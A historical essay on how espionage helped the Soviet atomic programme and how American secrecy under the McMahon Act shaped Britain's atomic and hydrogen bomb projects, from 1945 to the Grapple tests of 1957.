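German specialists helped turn ore into usable metal. About 200 of them came to the Soviet Union after the war, and Nikolaus Riehl, who ran the work on uranium metal, received the country's highest civilian honour after the 1949 test. None of them worked on the bomb itself. When the Soviet diffusion plant ran into trouble, Kikoin invited some of the Germans to inspect it. They were amazed at its size but had no suggestions for fixing the problem.

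The plutonium works in the Urals took longest. Around 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, helped build it in 1947 and 1948. The production reactor reached full power in June 1948, broke down repeatedly and closed for major repairs from January to late March 1949. Those dates are Shamberg's, which are more specific than Holloway's recollection that the closure lasted a year. The separation plant delivered its first plutonium in February 1949. The metal parts for the bomb were ready at the beginning of August, about four weeks before the test.

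This timetable suggests that the supply of fissile material, not the weapon design, determined when the Soviet Union could test. Khariton's laboratory needed time to verify and engineer the design, but it had the American plan nearly four years before it had enough plutonium to build the bomb.

The uranium programme also shows that excellent information was not enough. Fuchs knew the theory of gaseous diffusion thoroughly, and the Smyth Report had described the method publicly. The Soviets began building a diffusion plant at the end of 1945, and its first sections started up in 1948. The machinery kept failing, and Beria gave the staff three months to fix it or go to prison. Even then the plant could not enrich uranium far enough for a weapon, and a second plant, which used giant magnets, had to finish the job. The first Soviet bomb containing enriched uranium came in 1951, two years behind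 the plutonium programme, because the Soviets had to learn for themselves how to make thousands of machines run together without leaks or breakdowns.

### How much time espionage saved

The Joint Committee's staff estimated in April 1951 that four men had together advanced the Soviet programme "by 18 months as a minimum". The four were Fuchs, Greenglass, Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950. The staff reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945, their own project would probably have been at least 18 months further along.

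The comparison is rough. The American project had plenty of ore and, from 1942, almost unlimited money, so better information would have led quickly to progress. The Soviets had neither until after Hiroshima. The staff also counted Pontecorvo among the spies without any proof that he had spied before he fled, and they knew nothing of Hall or Seborer. These errors have opposite effects, and it is hard to say which is larger.

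Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and Groves each estimated that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets up to about a year. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had covered the Manhattan Project from inside, thought it was at least three years and perhaps ten, but he seems to have been expressing shock more than calculating. Shamberg reports a common Russian view that copying the American design saved a year.

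Historians have not moved far from these figures. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range. He cites Richard Rhodes, who settled on two years mainly because the Soviets learned in March 1943 that reactors could make bomb material, which they would otherwise have learned from the Americans' announcements in August 1945. Rhodes's estimate assumes they would not have worked it out themselves in the meantime. It also counts 29 months in which Kurchatov had a few dozen scientists and hardly any uranium. The early knowledge let Kurchatov choose plutonium in 1943 and plan his laboratory's work around it, but it probably saved a good deal less than 29 months. Carnegie Corporation summarised Holloway's view in 1995 as a saving of months or even years. In 2018 Holloway said only that the Soviets would have gone more slowly without the intelligence.

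Espionage seems to have saved the Soviets one to two years, with the lower half of that range more likely. If the design was ready long before the plutonium, saving a year on the design did not bring the test forward by a year. The Soviets probably gained more by avoiding dead ends when choosing which factories to build. By Kurchatov's estimate, the 100 tons of German uranium saved about as much time on his first reactor as Fuchs did on the bomb.

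### What the Americans expected

In September 1949, Truman's announcement of the Soviet test surprised almost everyone in Washington. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the earlier forecasts, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the intelligence agencies.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
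| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In about 6 years |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In 5 years, around 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | By January 1951 |

On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, the CIA repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb. But the Soviets thought they were late. Kurchatov's first target date had been 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss it.

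Espionage explains only part of the American mistake. Without their spies, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between mid-1950 and mid-1951, according to the estimates above. That is close to what the physicists and the British predicted, and still at least two years before the CIA's most probable date.

The CIA's analysts went wrong mostly because they underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. Groves had helped to set up an Anglo-American agency that, by Gordin's account, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and the analysts assumed that the Soviets could not find enough elsewhere. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of the metal a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium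 metal, and 30 tons was enough to make as much as 60 tons of it a month. The analysts judged that the Soviets did not have that much ore, and kept their estimate. Until at least 1950 they also believed that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets.

Britain shared the mistake. The McMahon Act had not ended British and American cooperation in watching the Soviet project. In the CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a veteran of the work recalls how wartime contacts became regular channels between the two countries. According to one State Department memorandum, the estimates of Soviet uranium mining were the part of this work that the two countries' analysts had done together.

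Gordin finds that people with the most access to secrets generally guessed the latest dates. Groves knew how much industry the bomb had taken and how little uranium the Soviets seemed to have, and he could not imagine a ruined country managing it. Gordin doesn't think this makes the physicists better forecasters. Uranium shortages and weak industry did slow the Soviets most, just as Groves expected. But Groves left out Stalin's power to starve the civilian economy, use prison labour and take factories and ore from Eastern Europe. Stalin seems to have understood the American view well. According to the memoir of the director of the Central Asian mines, Stalin told him that the Americans expected to keep their monopoly for 10 to 15 years and had based their strategy on it.

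### Whether the secrecy failed

The leaks that helped the Soviets most, from the MAUD findings in 1941 to the plan of the bomb in 1945, all came before the McMahon Act, so it is fairer to blame wartime security than the Act. Security failed even though General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took secrecy very seriously. The Soviet Union was an ally at the time, and the FBI was not responsible for vetting the project's staff.

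The United States seems to have protected its atomic secrets better after 1946. The Joint Committee's staff wrote in 1951 that they knew of no successful atomic espionage against the country since mid-1946. Some spies may have gone undetected, as Seborer did for 70 years, but he too spied during the war. The improvement may have come more from the FBI investigations the Act required, and from the departure of many wartime staff, than from the Act's ban on sharing information with foreign governments.

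The case of Fuchs suggests that the ban kept some American work from the Soviets. He returned to England in mid-1946, became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, and kept passing secrets to the Soviets until 1949. In 1948 he told them about American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, but only as they stood in the spring of 1946, before he left Los Alamos. When he visited the United States in November 1947, officials limited him to talks on declassifying wartime information and to unclassified science. If the United States had kept up a full exchange with Britain, new American work would have reached him for two or three more years. Congress did not know about his spying in 1946, but it was right that secrets could leak from an ally's laboratory.

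It is less clear that the information the Soviets missed would have changed much. The United States first tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. Holloway is confident that Soviet physicists reached that design themselves, because they wrote in their letter proposing the test that they did not know whether the Americans had used the same idea. They were three years behind without spies' help on that design, and had been four years behind on the atomic bomb with a great deal of help. This does not prove that espionage was worthless, because by the 1950s the Soviets already had the factories and experienced staff. A public statement again had more visible effect than a secret. Soviet physicists had recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until Truman announced the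 American programme early in 1950. Stalin signed the orders within about a month.

Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended a round of talks on restoring cooperation with Britain. The Manhattan Project had admitted him to Los Alamos as a member of the British mission, accepting Britain's written assurances without asking how it had checked him. The British government had known since 1941 that German police files named him as a communist, though it could not verify the claim. According to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Moscow got most of its information about the American project through Britain for about two years.

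But Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were Americans, so excluding the British would not have kept them out of Los Alamos. It would also have deprived the project of people it needed. Bethe called Fuchs one of the most valuable men in his division. The Joint Committee's staff, who had good reason to emphasize the damage, reported that American scientists almost unanimously agreed that the bomb would have come significantly later without their British and Canadian colleagues.

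## Britain: the bomb tested in 1952

British ministers chose to make plutonium while they still expected American help. On 18 December 1945 the Gen 75 Committee, a small group that Attlee informally called the Atomic Bomb Committee, approved a reactor and a separation plant "with the highest urgency and importance". The two would cost about £20 million and make enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. Britain's talks with the Americans on sharing information deadlocked only in April 1946.

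### The decision to build a bomb

Britain's scientists had disagreed about which fissile material to make. Those who had stayed in Britain during the war had done much of the early research on gaseous diffusion, and they wanted uranium-235. Those who had worked in America wanted plutonium because it was the more efficient explosive, even though they did not know how to design a production reactor and knew little about plutonium chemistry. The government chose plutonium mainly because a reactor was cheaper than an enrichment plant of equal output. A reactor also made better use of scarce uranium.

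Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, took charge of the programme in March 1946 and soon began to doubt the plan. He had heard that the Wigner effect, the damage that neutrons do to the graphite in a reactor, had almost shut down Hanford. When he visited the United States that May, Groves advised him not to build a reactor at all. Portal could do little to check this advice, because Groves had kept the British away from Hanford and its records.

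The scientists also wanted a gaseous diffusion plant, partly to enrich used reactor fuel so that the reactors could run on it again. It would cost another £30 million to £40 million. In October 1946 the Gen 75 Committee was about to refuse the money when Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, arrived late. Michael Perrin, an official who was there, recalled that Bevin complained about how the American secretary of state had just talked to him, and did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to that way. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack flying on top of it," Bevin said. The ministers were discussing an enrichment plant that contributed nothing to the bomb tested in 1952, though people often quote this remark as the moment when Britain decided to have the bomb.

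By then the Royal Air Force had formally asked for an atomic bomb, and the Chiefs of Staff thought Britain would need 200 by 1957, but ministers had not yet decided to make any. On 8 January 1947 Portal put the question to another small committee, Gen 163, which agreed to develop atomic bombs and to put William Penney in charge of the work. Nobody told Penney until May. Parliament learned of the project on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister gave an indirect answer to a question he had arranged with a friendly backbencher.

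Margaret Gowing, the official historian, wrote that the decision "emerged" from a set of general assumptions and was not a response to any immediate military threat. Ministers felt that a great power had to own every major new weapon, and that scientific superiority had to make up for Britain's small manpower. Attlee gave a more specific reason in his 1961 memoirs. NATO did not exist in January 1947, and he feared the United States might return to isolationism. "We couldn't take risks with British security in the meantime," he wrote.

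Attlee gave this explanation with hindsight, after the alliance he had been waiting for was formed in 1949. But it fits the warnings his government received at the time. In September 1945 an Admiralty study warned that an enemy could build 500 bombs in ten years of peace, and that 50 of them could put Britain out of action as a military base overnight. The government was also willing to pay for the project when it could barely afford to. In early 1947 a coal shortage shut British factories, and the country depended on American and Canadian loans.

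Neither explanation depends on the McMahon Act. American reactor data would not have protected Britain if the United States had withdrawn from Europe, or satisfied people who thought a great power should have its own bomb. Bevin's outburst suggests American behaviour helped the British project in at least one meeting. Still, Gowing found that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well entrenched in 1943. Britain would almost certainly have wanted its own bomb even if Congress had made an exception for Britain. American cooperation could have changed how Britain got one, and the bargaining between 1947 and 1950 shows how much the British would have given up for it.

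### Uranium and the modus vivendi

Britain's best bargaining asset was uranium ore from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, the richest in the world. British interests controlled 30 per cent of the stock in the company that owned it. Since 1944 the British and American governments had been buying the ore together through the Combined Development Trust. All of it went to the United States during the war, but in 1946 Groves and Chadwick agreed to split new deliveries equally. Britain could pay for its half in sterling and did not have to bid against the Americans.

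Britain had no large reactors yet, so its uranium ore piled up. The McMahon Act added to the stockpile by restricting uranium exports from the United States, which led the two governments to store some of their joint ore at Springfields in Lancashire. By late 1947 there were about 3,200 tons in Britain, while the Americans were running short. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told senators that some of the Commission's operations would have had to close without a new arrangement.

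Some members of Congress wanted to make uranium a condition of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Europe. Lovett opposed this. He argued in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) that no British government could surrender such an important asset for a sum that would hardly affect its financial crisis. His colleagues agreed to keep uranium and aid apart. But when talks with the British opened in December, Lovett told them that the Americans had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of Congress's debates on European aid, according to the State Department minutes. The British could presumably guess that Congress might tie aid to uranium if the talks failed.

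The British delegates arrived with orders not to ship any of their ore stock. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult their superiors, and they returned willing to release some of it. Lovett told Congress that the Americans had persuaded them by arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if an ore shortage handicapped American bomb production.

On 7 January 1948 the American, British and Canadian representatives on the Combined Policy Committee each declared that his government would proceed under a modus vivendi, a temporary working arrangement. They recorded the declarations in the committee's minutes, which avoided a vote in the US Senate. The Americans had rejected this method in April 1946 but accepted it once they needed uranium ore.

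| Subject | Before | Under the modus vivendi |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | The United States needed British consent | No consent needed |
| Britain's commercial use of atomic energy | The American president could set the terms | No American limit |
| Sharing after the war | Roosevelt's promise of full collaboration | Cooperation in agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed |
| New ore from the Congo | Equal shares | All to the United States in 1948 and 1949 |
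| Ore stored in Britain | About 3,200 tons, under British control | Surplus available to the United States if it ran short |

The Americans got nearly everything they wanted. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who had been angry about the British veto over the bomb, said the negotiators had won more than he thought possible. Britain was no longer bound by the clause in the Quebec Agreement that had let the president limit British atomic industry. The Americans also accepted that Britain would need about 2,000 tons of ore by the end of 1949 for two large reactors, and so in effect accepted its plutonium programme.

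Britain gained little on information exchange beyond the hope of more. The British ambassador said he expected the partnership "to develop and extend rapidly". In July 1948 the American members of the committee decided not to propose any additions to the nine agreed areas of exchange, at a meeting where they discussed a warning from the Atomic Energy Commission that British plutonium seemed to be meant for weapons. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948), Lovett replied that the Americans had never assumed otherwise and that the British had told them in March that it was for weapons. He thought the United States and Canada might one day persuade Britain to keep its bombs in Canada.

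Britain seems to have given up its ore for little in return, but it had not yet built the reactors that would use most of it, and holding out might have put Marshall aid at risk. The deal did not leave the British programme short of ore. Once Britain had used up most of its early supply, the Americans agreed to release about 500 tons from the stock at Springfields, and similar amounts for 1951 and 1952. Britain cancelled one planned reactor in 1949, but a shortage of ore did not determine the date of its first bomb.

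### The talks of 1949 and 1950

The ore allocations would run out at the end of 1949, which gave Britain another chance to bargain. In May the State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) recommended new talks and early consultation with leaders in Congress. Several senators were hostile. According to the State Department record of a July meeting, Hickenlooper argued that the United States could get its raw materials without offering wider cooperation. The Soviet test in August strengthened the case for pooling efforts, and talks began in Washington on 20 September. Attlee told the House of Commons that the first round had made good progress and that the talks would resume on 28 November (Hansard, 1949).

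The British wanted almost everything needed to turn ore into weapons to be in Britain, even if they made only a few weapons. On 2 December, Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, set out an American plan to bring leading British scientists into the American programme instead. Arneson sent the British a written copy (*The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*, 1949). Wilson argued that the scientists' ideas would quickly improve a large stock of weapons in America, whereas building plants in Britain would take up most of their time for several years. His plan would "necessarily curtail" weapons work in Britain, though British factories could still make some components.

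Britain rejected an American offer of bombs in exchange for closing its own programme. The British said it would not be "compatible with our status as a first class power" to depend on others for such an important weapon. They offered instead to stop producing atomic bombs if the two countries exchanged information fully and the Americans stored bombs in Britain under British control. By 12 December diplomats in Washington were telling reporters about a draft agreement in which only the United States would make bombs, according to Papers Past's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*.

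This counter-offer is the best evidence of what Britain would have done with full cooperation. The government insisted on having a bomb but was apparently willing to give up making its own. If the Americans had accepted, Britain would have had atomic weapons well before its own target date of late 1952, and might never have done much of the work described below.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed the deal, as did Senators Hickenlooper and Vandenberg. British police arrested Fuchs on 2 February 1950, and the proposal failed. The deal was already in trouble before his arrest, which gets most of the blame. The McMahon Act barred the Commission from giving fissile material to a foreign government, so Congress would almost certainly have had to change the law before the United States could hand over bombs. Hickenlooper and Vandenberg both sat on the committee that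 would have considered the change.

### Building reactors without Hanford's records

Christopher Hinton, an engineer from the chemical company ICI, had been designing Britain's atomic factories since February 1946. He worked from a former munitions factory at Risley in Lancashire, for much less pay than ICI had offered him. Between January 1946 and March 1953 the government spent £44 million on building nuclear weapons facilities.

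Hinton had few choices about the type of reactor because Britain had no enriched uranium or heavy water. Its reactors had to run on natural uranium and use graphite to slow the neutrons. The first was GLEEP, a small research reactor that started up at Harwell on 15 August 1947. BEPO, which was 60 times as powerful, followed on 5 July 1948. British scientists at the Montreal laboratory had designed it in 1945 and 1946, and it closely resembled an early American reactor at Oak Ridge. Wartime experience and published physics were enough to build reactors of this size.

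The McMahon Act cut off supplies as well as information. ICI had built a small plant to make uranium metal, but the Act stopped the American uranium oxide it needed. Hinton's team replaced that plant with a new factory at Springfields, built for £5.5 million on the site of an old poison gas plant. The factory produced its first metal in October 1948.

The production reactors were harder. Hinton's engineers first assumed they would cool them with water, as the Americans did at Hanford. This would have taken a great deal of very pure water, and a reactor of this type could overheat dangerously if the water supply failed. The Americans had built far from any town for this reason, but in Britain only the north and west of Scotland were remote enough. By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas instead. He preferred helium, but most of it came from the United States, which would not supply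 it for making weapons. So the engineers used air, and in September 1947 construction began at Windscale, on the coast of Cumberland.

American advice then saved the British from a serious mistake. In May and June 1948 three American specialists visited Britain under the modus vivendi. One of them, the reactor designer Walter Zinn, gave the British crucial information about the Wigner effect. They already knew about the problem but lacked the measurements that the Americans had gathered by running Hanford for several years. Workers were already machining the graphite blocks for Windscale when new calculations forced the designers to change how the blocks fitted together.

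The visit also shows how much depended on the way officials read the rules. It took place under the eighth area of exchange, which covered reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted", according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). The Windscale reactors wasted all their power, because fans blew the heat up a chimney. Lilienthal thanked the British for their openness with the visitors, but the visit led the Commission to warn about British weapons, and the Americans became no more generous afterwards.

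The two Windscale reactors started operating in October 1950 and June 1951. They made less plutonium than planned because the designers had miscalculated. Hanford's operating records would at least have let the designers check their figures against real results. A fire in October 1957 closed both reactors permanently.

### Plutonium and enriched uranium

Britain's method for separating plutonium came from the British and Canadian work at Montreal. The American process at Hanford left the uranium hard to recover, but the Montreal process recovered it along with the plutonium, an advantage for a country short of ore. If Britain had been free to copy Hanford, it might have adopted the more wasteful process.

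But the British had tested their process on only a tiny scale, and they had very little material to practise on. The Canadian reactor at Chalk River was their only source of plutonium after 1946, and its used fuel did not reach Britain until the middle of 1948. Harwell did not have a proper laboratory for such radioactive material until 1949. Engineers ran a pilot plant at Chalk River until 1950, but many of them still worried that the full-sized plant would not work. They finished it on schedule in April 1951. It received its first radioactive fuel on 25 February 1952, ran for twelve years and exceeded its targets.

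Turning the plutonium into pure metal caused more trouble. Windscale cast its first billet on 31 March 1952, but it was too impure for a bomb, and Penney needed enough metal by 1 August. Scientists at Harwell and Windscale had to work further on the process before they could send him a first shipment in June. He met the deadline partly because changes to his design had reduced the amount he needed. American metallurgists had solved similar problems seven years earlier, and their help would probably have saved months.

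Enrichment came last, although it was the subject in which the British had the most experience. The gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst, near Chester, cost £14 million. It started production in 1953 but did not make highly enriched uranium until 1954. One delay was unrelated to American secrecy. Engineers at Springfields chose an untried way to make the uranium gas that Capenhurst needed, and they had to redesign the plant for £250,000 when it performed badly. British scientists understood the theory of gaseous diffusion as well as anyone, but they had no experience of running a diffusion plant.

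### Copying the Nagasaki bomb

Penney knew more than anyone else in Britain about American atomic weapons. He had worked at Los Alamos and watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves considered him indispensable. Groves asked him to help with the American bomb tests at Bikini in 1946, and Penney was away from March to October, while Congress finished the McMahon Act. In November 1946 he sent Portal a plan for a British weapons team, and for security reasons he had to type it himself.

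His team decided to copy the plutonium bomb the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. The British had left their written records at Los Alamos, so the returning scientists wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let them avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was the most useful of them because he remembered a great deal and had taken papers out of the laboratory.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used what happened next as evidence that diagrams and equations are not enough to make a bomb. They argued that much of the necessary skill is tacit and could die out if people stopped designing weapons, so that a later country would have to do something close to inventing the bomb again. They pointed out in *The Independent* that even the Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated the difficulty.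 Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing a bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

The British also underestimated how many staff they would need. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff to work on both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* explains why the manual helped less than the team had hoped. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, in many different divisions, but nobody had seen every part of the work. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they often did not know how to make the components.

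No one on the team knew how to make a container for molten plutonium that the metal would not attack. Explosive parts, which the team thought it understood well, shrank unevenly in their moulds. The women who assembled the firing circuits had to practise techniques that the engineers had only just invented. Physicists had to repeat experiments that they knew the Americans had already done, because the exact results were still at Los Alamos.

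British choices caused some of the delay. The Americans had finished assembling the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought taking off with a complete weapon was unsafe and wanted the bomber's crew to finish the assembly in the air. They then worried that the bomb might go off accidentally during this step, and in September 1950 Penney changed the central part of the design. He changed it again in 1951. Both changes required new calculations, and the second made the bomb more sensitive to small flaws in the explosives. Trials did not reassure the team until the summer of 1952.

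Penney also had to compete for staff. He first asked for 220 people and by the middle of 1948 needed nearly 500, which meant taking people from other defence projects and cancelling some of them. The armed forces projects that suffered included guided missiles. When his group split from the government's armaments laboratory, both wanted the same 30 key specialists, and Penney kept 25. His group moved to Aldermaston, a former airfield in Berkshire, but did not take over the plutonium building there until April 1952.

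Penney's team exploded the bomb on 3 October 1952 aboard HMS Plym, an old frigate anchored off the Monte Bello Islands in Australia. It worked at the first attempt. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests in every country after the United States seem to have succeeded, and that this is awkward for their argument. If tacit knowledge were very hard to replace, some of the first bombs should have failed.

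Another difficulty is that Britain took more than five years to copy the American bomb and the Soviet Union took about four, even though Penney and several of his colleagues had worked at Los Alamos and no one on the Soviet team had. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that both copies took longer than the original, which fits the idea that a copier has to rediscover a lot. But most of those years went on building reactors and separating plutonium, and Stalin spent far more on this than Attlee could. The study convincingly explains why Penney needed a thousand people where he had expected a few hundred. It explains less about how long a country will take to get a bomb, which depends more on money and factories.

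### How much time the cutoff cost

Britain met its target of a test in late 1952, so the delay depends on how much earlier it could have aimed to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the length of the project partly to secrecy, but also to Britain's limited resources for making fissile material and the reluctance of other government departments to release skilled staff.

American help would probably have mattered most before September 1947, when construction began at Windscale. For 21 months after ministers approved the plutonium plant, its planners worried about the Wigner effect, designed for water cooling, changed to gas and looked for a site. Hanford's engineers could have answered many of their questions quickly, but could not have provided a ready-made design, because a reactor like Hanford's did not suit a crowded island. Later, American data would have helped with the reactors'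 plutonium output and the purity of the metal, and spared Penney's physicists some repeated experiments.

These savings cannot be added together. The plutonium and the explosive parts were both ready only in the summer of 1952, so help with just one of them would not have brought the test forward by much. Makins's estimates of six months or more for each obstacle cannot be added together either, because engineers were working on many of the obstacles at the same time. A full exchange of information from 1946, including plant designs, might have given Britain a bomb one to two years earlier. This is a rough estimate, and the lower end seems more likely because Britain would still have been short of money, steel and engineers. If it is about right, American secrecy delayed the British bomb by roughly as much time as espionage saved the Soviet Union.

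Exclusion arguably did Britain some good. By 1954 it could do everything from refining ore to enriching uranium, and thousands of its people had learned by doing the work. If Britain had accepted the American offer of 1949, it would have had bombs sooner, but it would have sent its best weapon scientists to America and had far less to fall back on if the two governments quarrelled again. *Stalking Horses*, a study of British civil nuclear engineering from 1946 to 1956, finds that competing with the huge American project made Hinton's already thrifty engineers thriftier. But it also calls the United States a "vital knowledge donor" in these years, so British engineers did not work entirely on their own.

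The bomb was also less impressive than the factories. Bomber Command received its first Blue Danube, the service version, in November 1953. *First Waltz*, a study of how Britain developed and deployed the weapon, describes the early ones as hand-made prototypes that the RAF put into service before testing them. The government had hoped that a successful test would persuade the Americans to share their secrets again. But Britain fell behind again in November 1952, when the United States tested its first hydrogen device a month after the explosion at Monte Bello.

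## Britain: the hydrogen bomb and the return of cooperation in 1958

The American hydrogen test of 1 November 1952 left Britain with little to offer in return for atomic secrets. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The bomb Penney's team exploded at Monte Bello had the force of 25,000 tons of TNT, or 25 kilotons. An American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific in March 1954 had the force of 15 million tons, or 15 megatons. Penney's bomb was better than anything the United States had in 1946, but by 1952 the Americans no longer needed help with weapons of that kind.

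Britain had already used its best bargaining asset, uranium ore, in the modus vivendi of 1948. Most members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw little benefit for the United States in sharing more, and they distrusted British security. In June 1951, sixteen months after the arrest of Fuchs, the British diplomat Donald Maclean defected to the Soviet Union. Maclean had sat on the Combined Policy Committee while it negotiated the modus vivendi.

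Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, wanted to help Britain. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was ashamed of it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its force from fusion, and Eisenhower afterward told Congress that the Act was obsolete. In December he and Churchill, who was prime minister again, met in Bermuda and discussed letting British aircraft carry American bombs in wartime. To carry them, the Royal Air Force needed to know how large and heavy the bombs were and how they fell, but the Act restricted even this information.

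### What the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened

Congress replaced the McMahon Act on 30 August 1954. The new Atomic Energy Act, *Public Law 703* (1954), kept the general ban on exchanging restricted data with other nations but made two exceptions.

Under one, the Atomic Energy Commission could share information on refining uranium, developing reactors, producing fissile material, protecting health and using atomic energy for peaceful purposes. This covered much of the know-how that Makins had asked Acheson for in 1947. But by the time American help with producing plutonium became lawful in August 1954, Britain had already learned to do it. Both Windscale reactors had been running for more than three years, and the separation plant for more than two.

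Under the other, the Defense Department could tell an ally what it needed to know to make defence plans, train its forces to use atomic weapons and defend against them, and judge what enemies could do with their own atomic weapons, provided the ally was making a substantial contribution to mutual defence.

Both exceptions excluded the design and manufacture of atomic weapons. The Defense Department could describe a weapon's size, weight, shape and explosive force, but only if it and the Commission agreed that this would not reveal anything important about the nuclear parts. This gave the Commission a veto, which it used to withhold information on hydrogen bombs that the Defense Department wanted to release. Commissioner Willard Libby told his colleagues that the United States needed to protect certain principles of these weapons. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, thought they would have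 to tell the British eventually, because the department wanted American, British and Canadian forces to be able to fight together.

Every exchange also required a formal agreement. The president had to state in writing that the agreement would promote American security without unreasonable risk, then submit it to the Joint Committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. The partner had to guarantee that it would not use any American material for weapons or any other military purpose.

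Britain signed an agreement of this kind in June 1955. A year later the administration agreed to share nuclear submarine technology as well, relying on the Attorney General's opinion that the 1954 Act permitted it. The Joint Committee disputed this, and also questioned whether British security met the standards of the 1955 agreement. With an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer. So the 1954 Act helped British forces prepare to use American weapons but gave British designers almost nothing.

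### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

At Bermuda, Churchill told Eisenhower that Britain did not intend to develop hydrogen bombs, because the RAF thought atomic bombs would be enough for most targets. The American test of March 1954 helped change his government's mind. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crewmen of a Japanese fishing boat.

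In the following weeks Penney briefed ministers' advisers on the new weapons, and the Chiefs of Staff recommended that Britain make its own. Sir Rhoderick McGrigor, the head of the navy, said that Britain needed one to "claim membership of the Allied H-Club". The fallout had also led to calls for a ban on nuclear testing, which the Eisenhower administration looked on favourably because the Americans had just finished a series of tests. A ban then would have stopped Britain from ever testing a hydrogen bomb.

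In June 1954 a committee of senior ministers under Churchill concluded that Britain had to remain a world power to "exercise a powerful influence in the counsels of the world". Churchill told the rest of the Cabinet on 7 July. Some ministers were annoyed that he had not consulted them, and the Cabinet did not agree to go ahead until 27 July.

Ministers hoped that a hydrogen bomb would restore cooperation with the United States and give Britain some influence over American defence policy. The McMahon Act, which Congress had passed partly to keep the bomb from spreading, had therefore given Britain an extra motive to build a much larger one. American secrecy had more to do with this decision than with the decision of 1947, though ministers also cared about Britain's status and the possible test ban.

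Lord Cherwell had told Churchill, "We think we know how to make an H-bomb." Penney was less confident, and he was right. Most of what the British knew came from a conference at Los Alamos in April 1946, which Fuchs and another member of the British mission had attended. The design discussed there did not work, and the Americans later had to abandon it. Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the same ideas, so Britain and the Soviet Union both started from that design.

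British scientists learned about the Soviet hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from its test in November 1955. Secrecy laws could not keep this information from them, because debris from an atomic explosion drifts through the air across borders. They found that the bomb had worked in two stages, with one explosion setting off another. Penney's scientists at Aldermaston had been unsure whether they needed one stage, two or three, but in April 1956 they settled on a two-stage design of their own.

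Informal contacts probably helped too. Penney often dined with old Manhattan Project colleagues when he visited the United States, and people who worked with him later said he learned a good deal at these dinners. An American official who handled intelligence exchanges recalled that the British were very good at getting information out of American scientists. Aldermaston also did some of its most difficult calculations on a new IBM 704 computer, which Britain could import from the United States even though American law protected the results of American hydrogen bomb research.

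Penney had trouble finding senior staff, as he had with the atomic bomb. In September 1954 the Admiralty released William Cook to be his deputy, and Cook gradually took over the work on the hydrogen bomb.

### The Grapple tests

Britain needed somewhere remote to test such large bombs. It had agreed with Australia not to test hydrogen bombs there, and New Zealand's prime minister refused to let Britain use the Kermadec Islands because he feared the public reaction before an election. The British chose Malden Island in the central Pacific for the explosions and nearby Christmas Island as a base. The United States also claimed Christmas Island but did not object. With pressure for a test ban growing, the planners aimed to have the test series, code-named Grapple, ready by 1 April 1957.

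| Date | Test | Explosive force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | Grapple 1 | About 300 kilotons | Hydrogen design, far weaker than planned |
| 31 May 1957 | Grapple 2 | 720 to 800 kilotons | In effect a very large atomic bomb |
| 19 June 1957 | Grapple 3 | About 200 kilotons | Modified version of the first design, weaker still |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 megatons | First success, well above the predicted 1 megaton |
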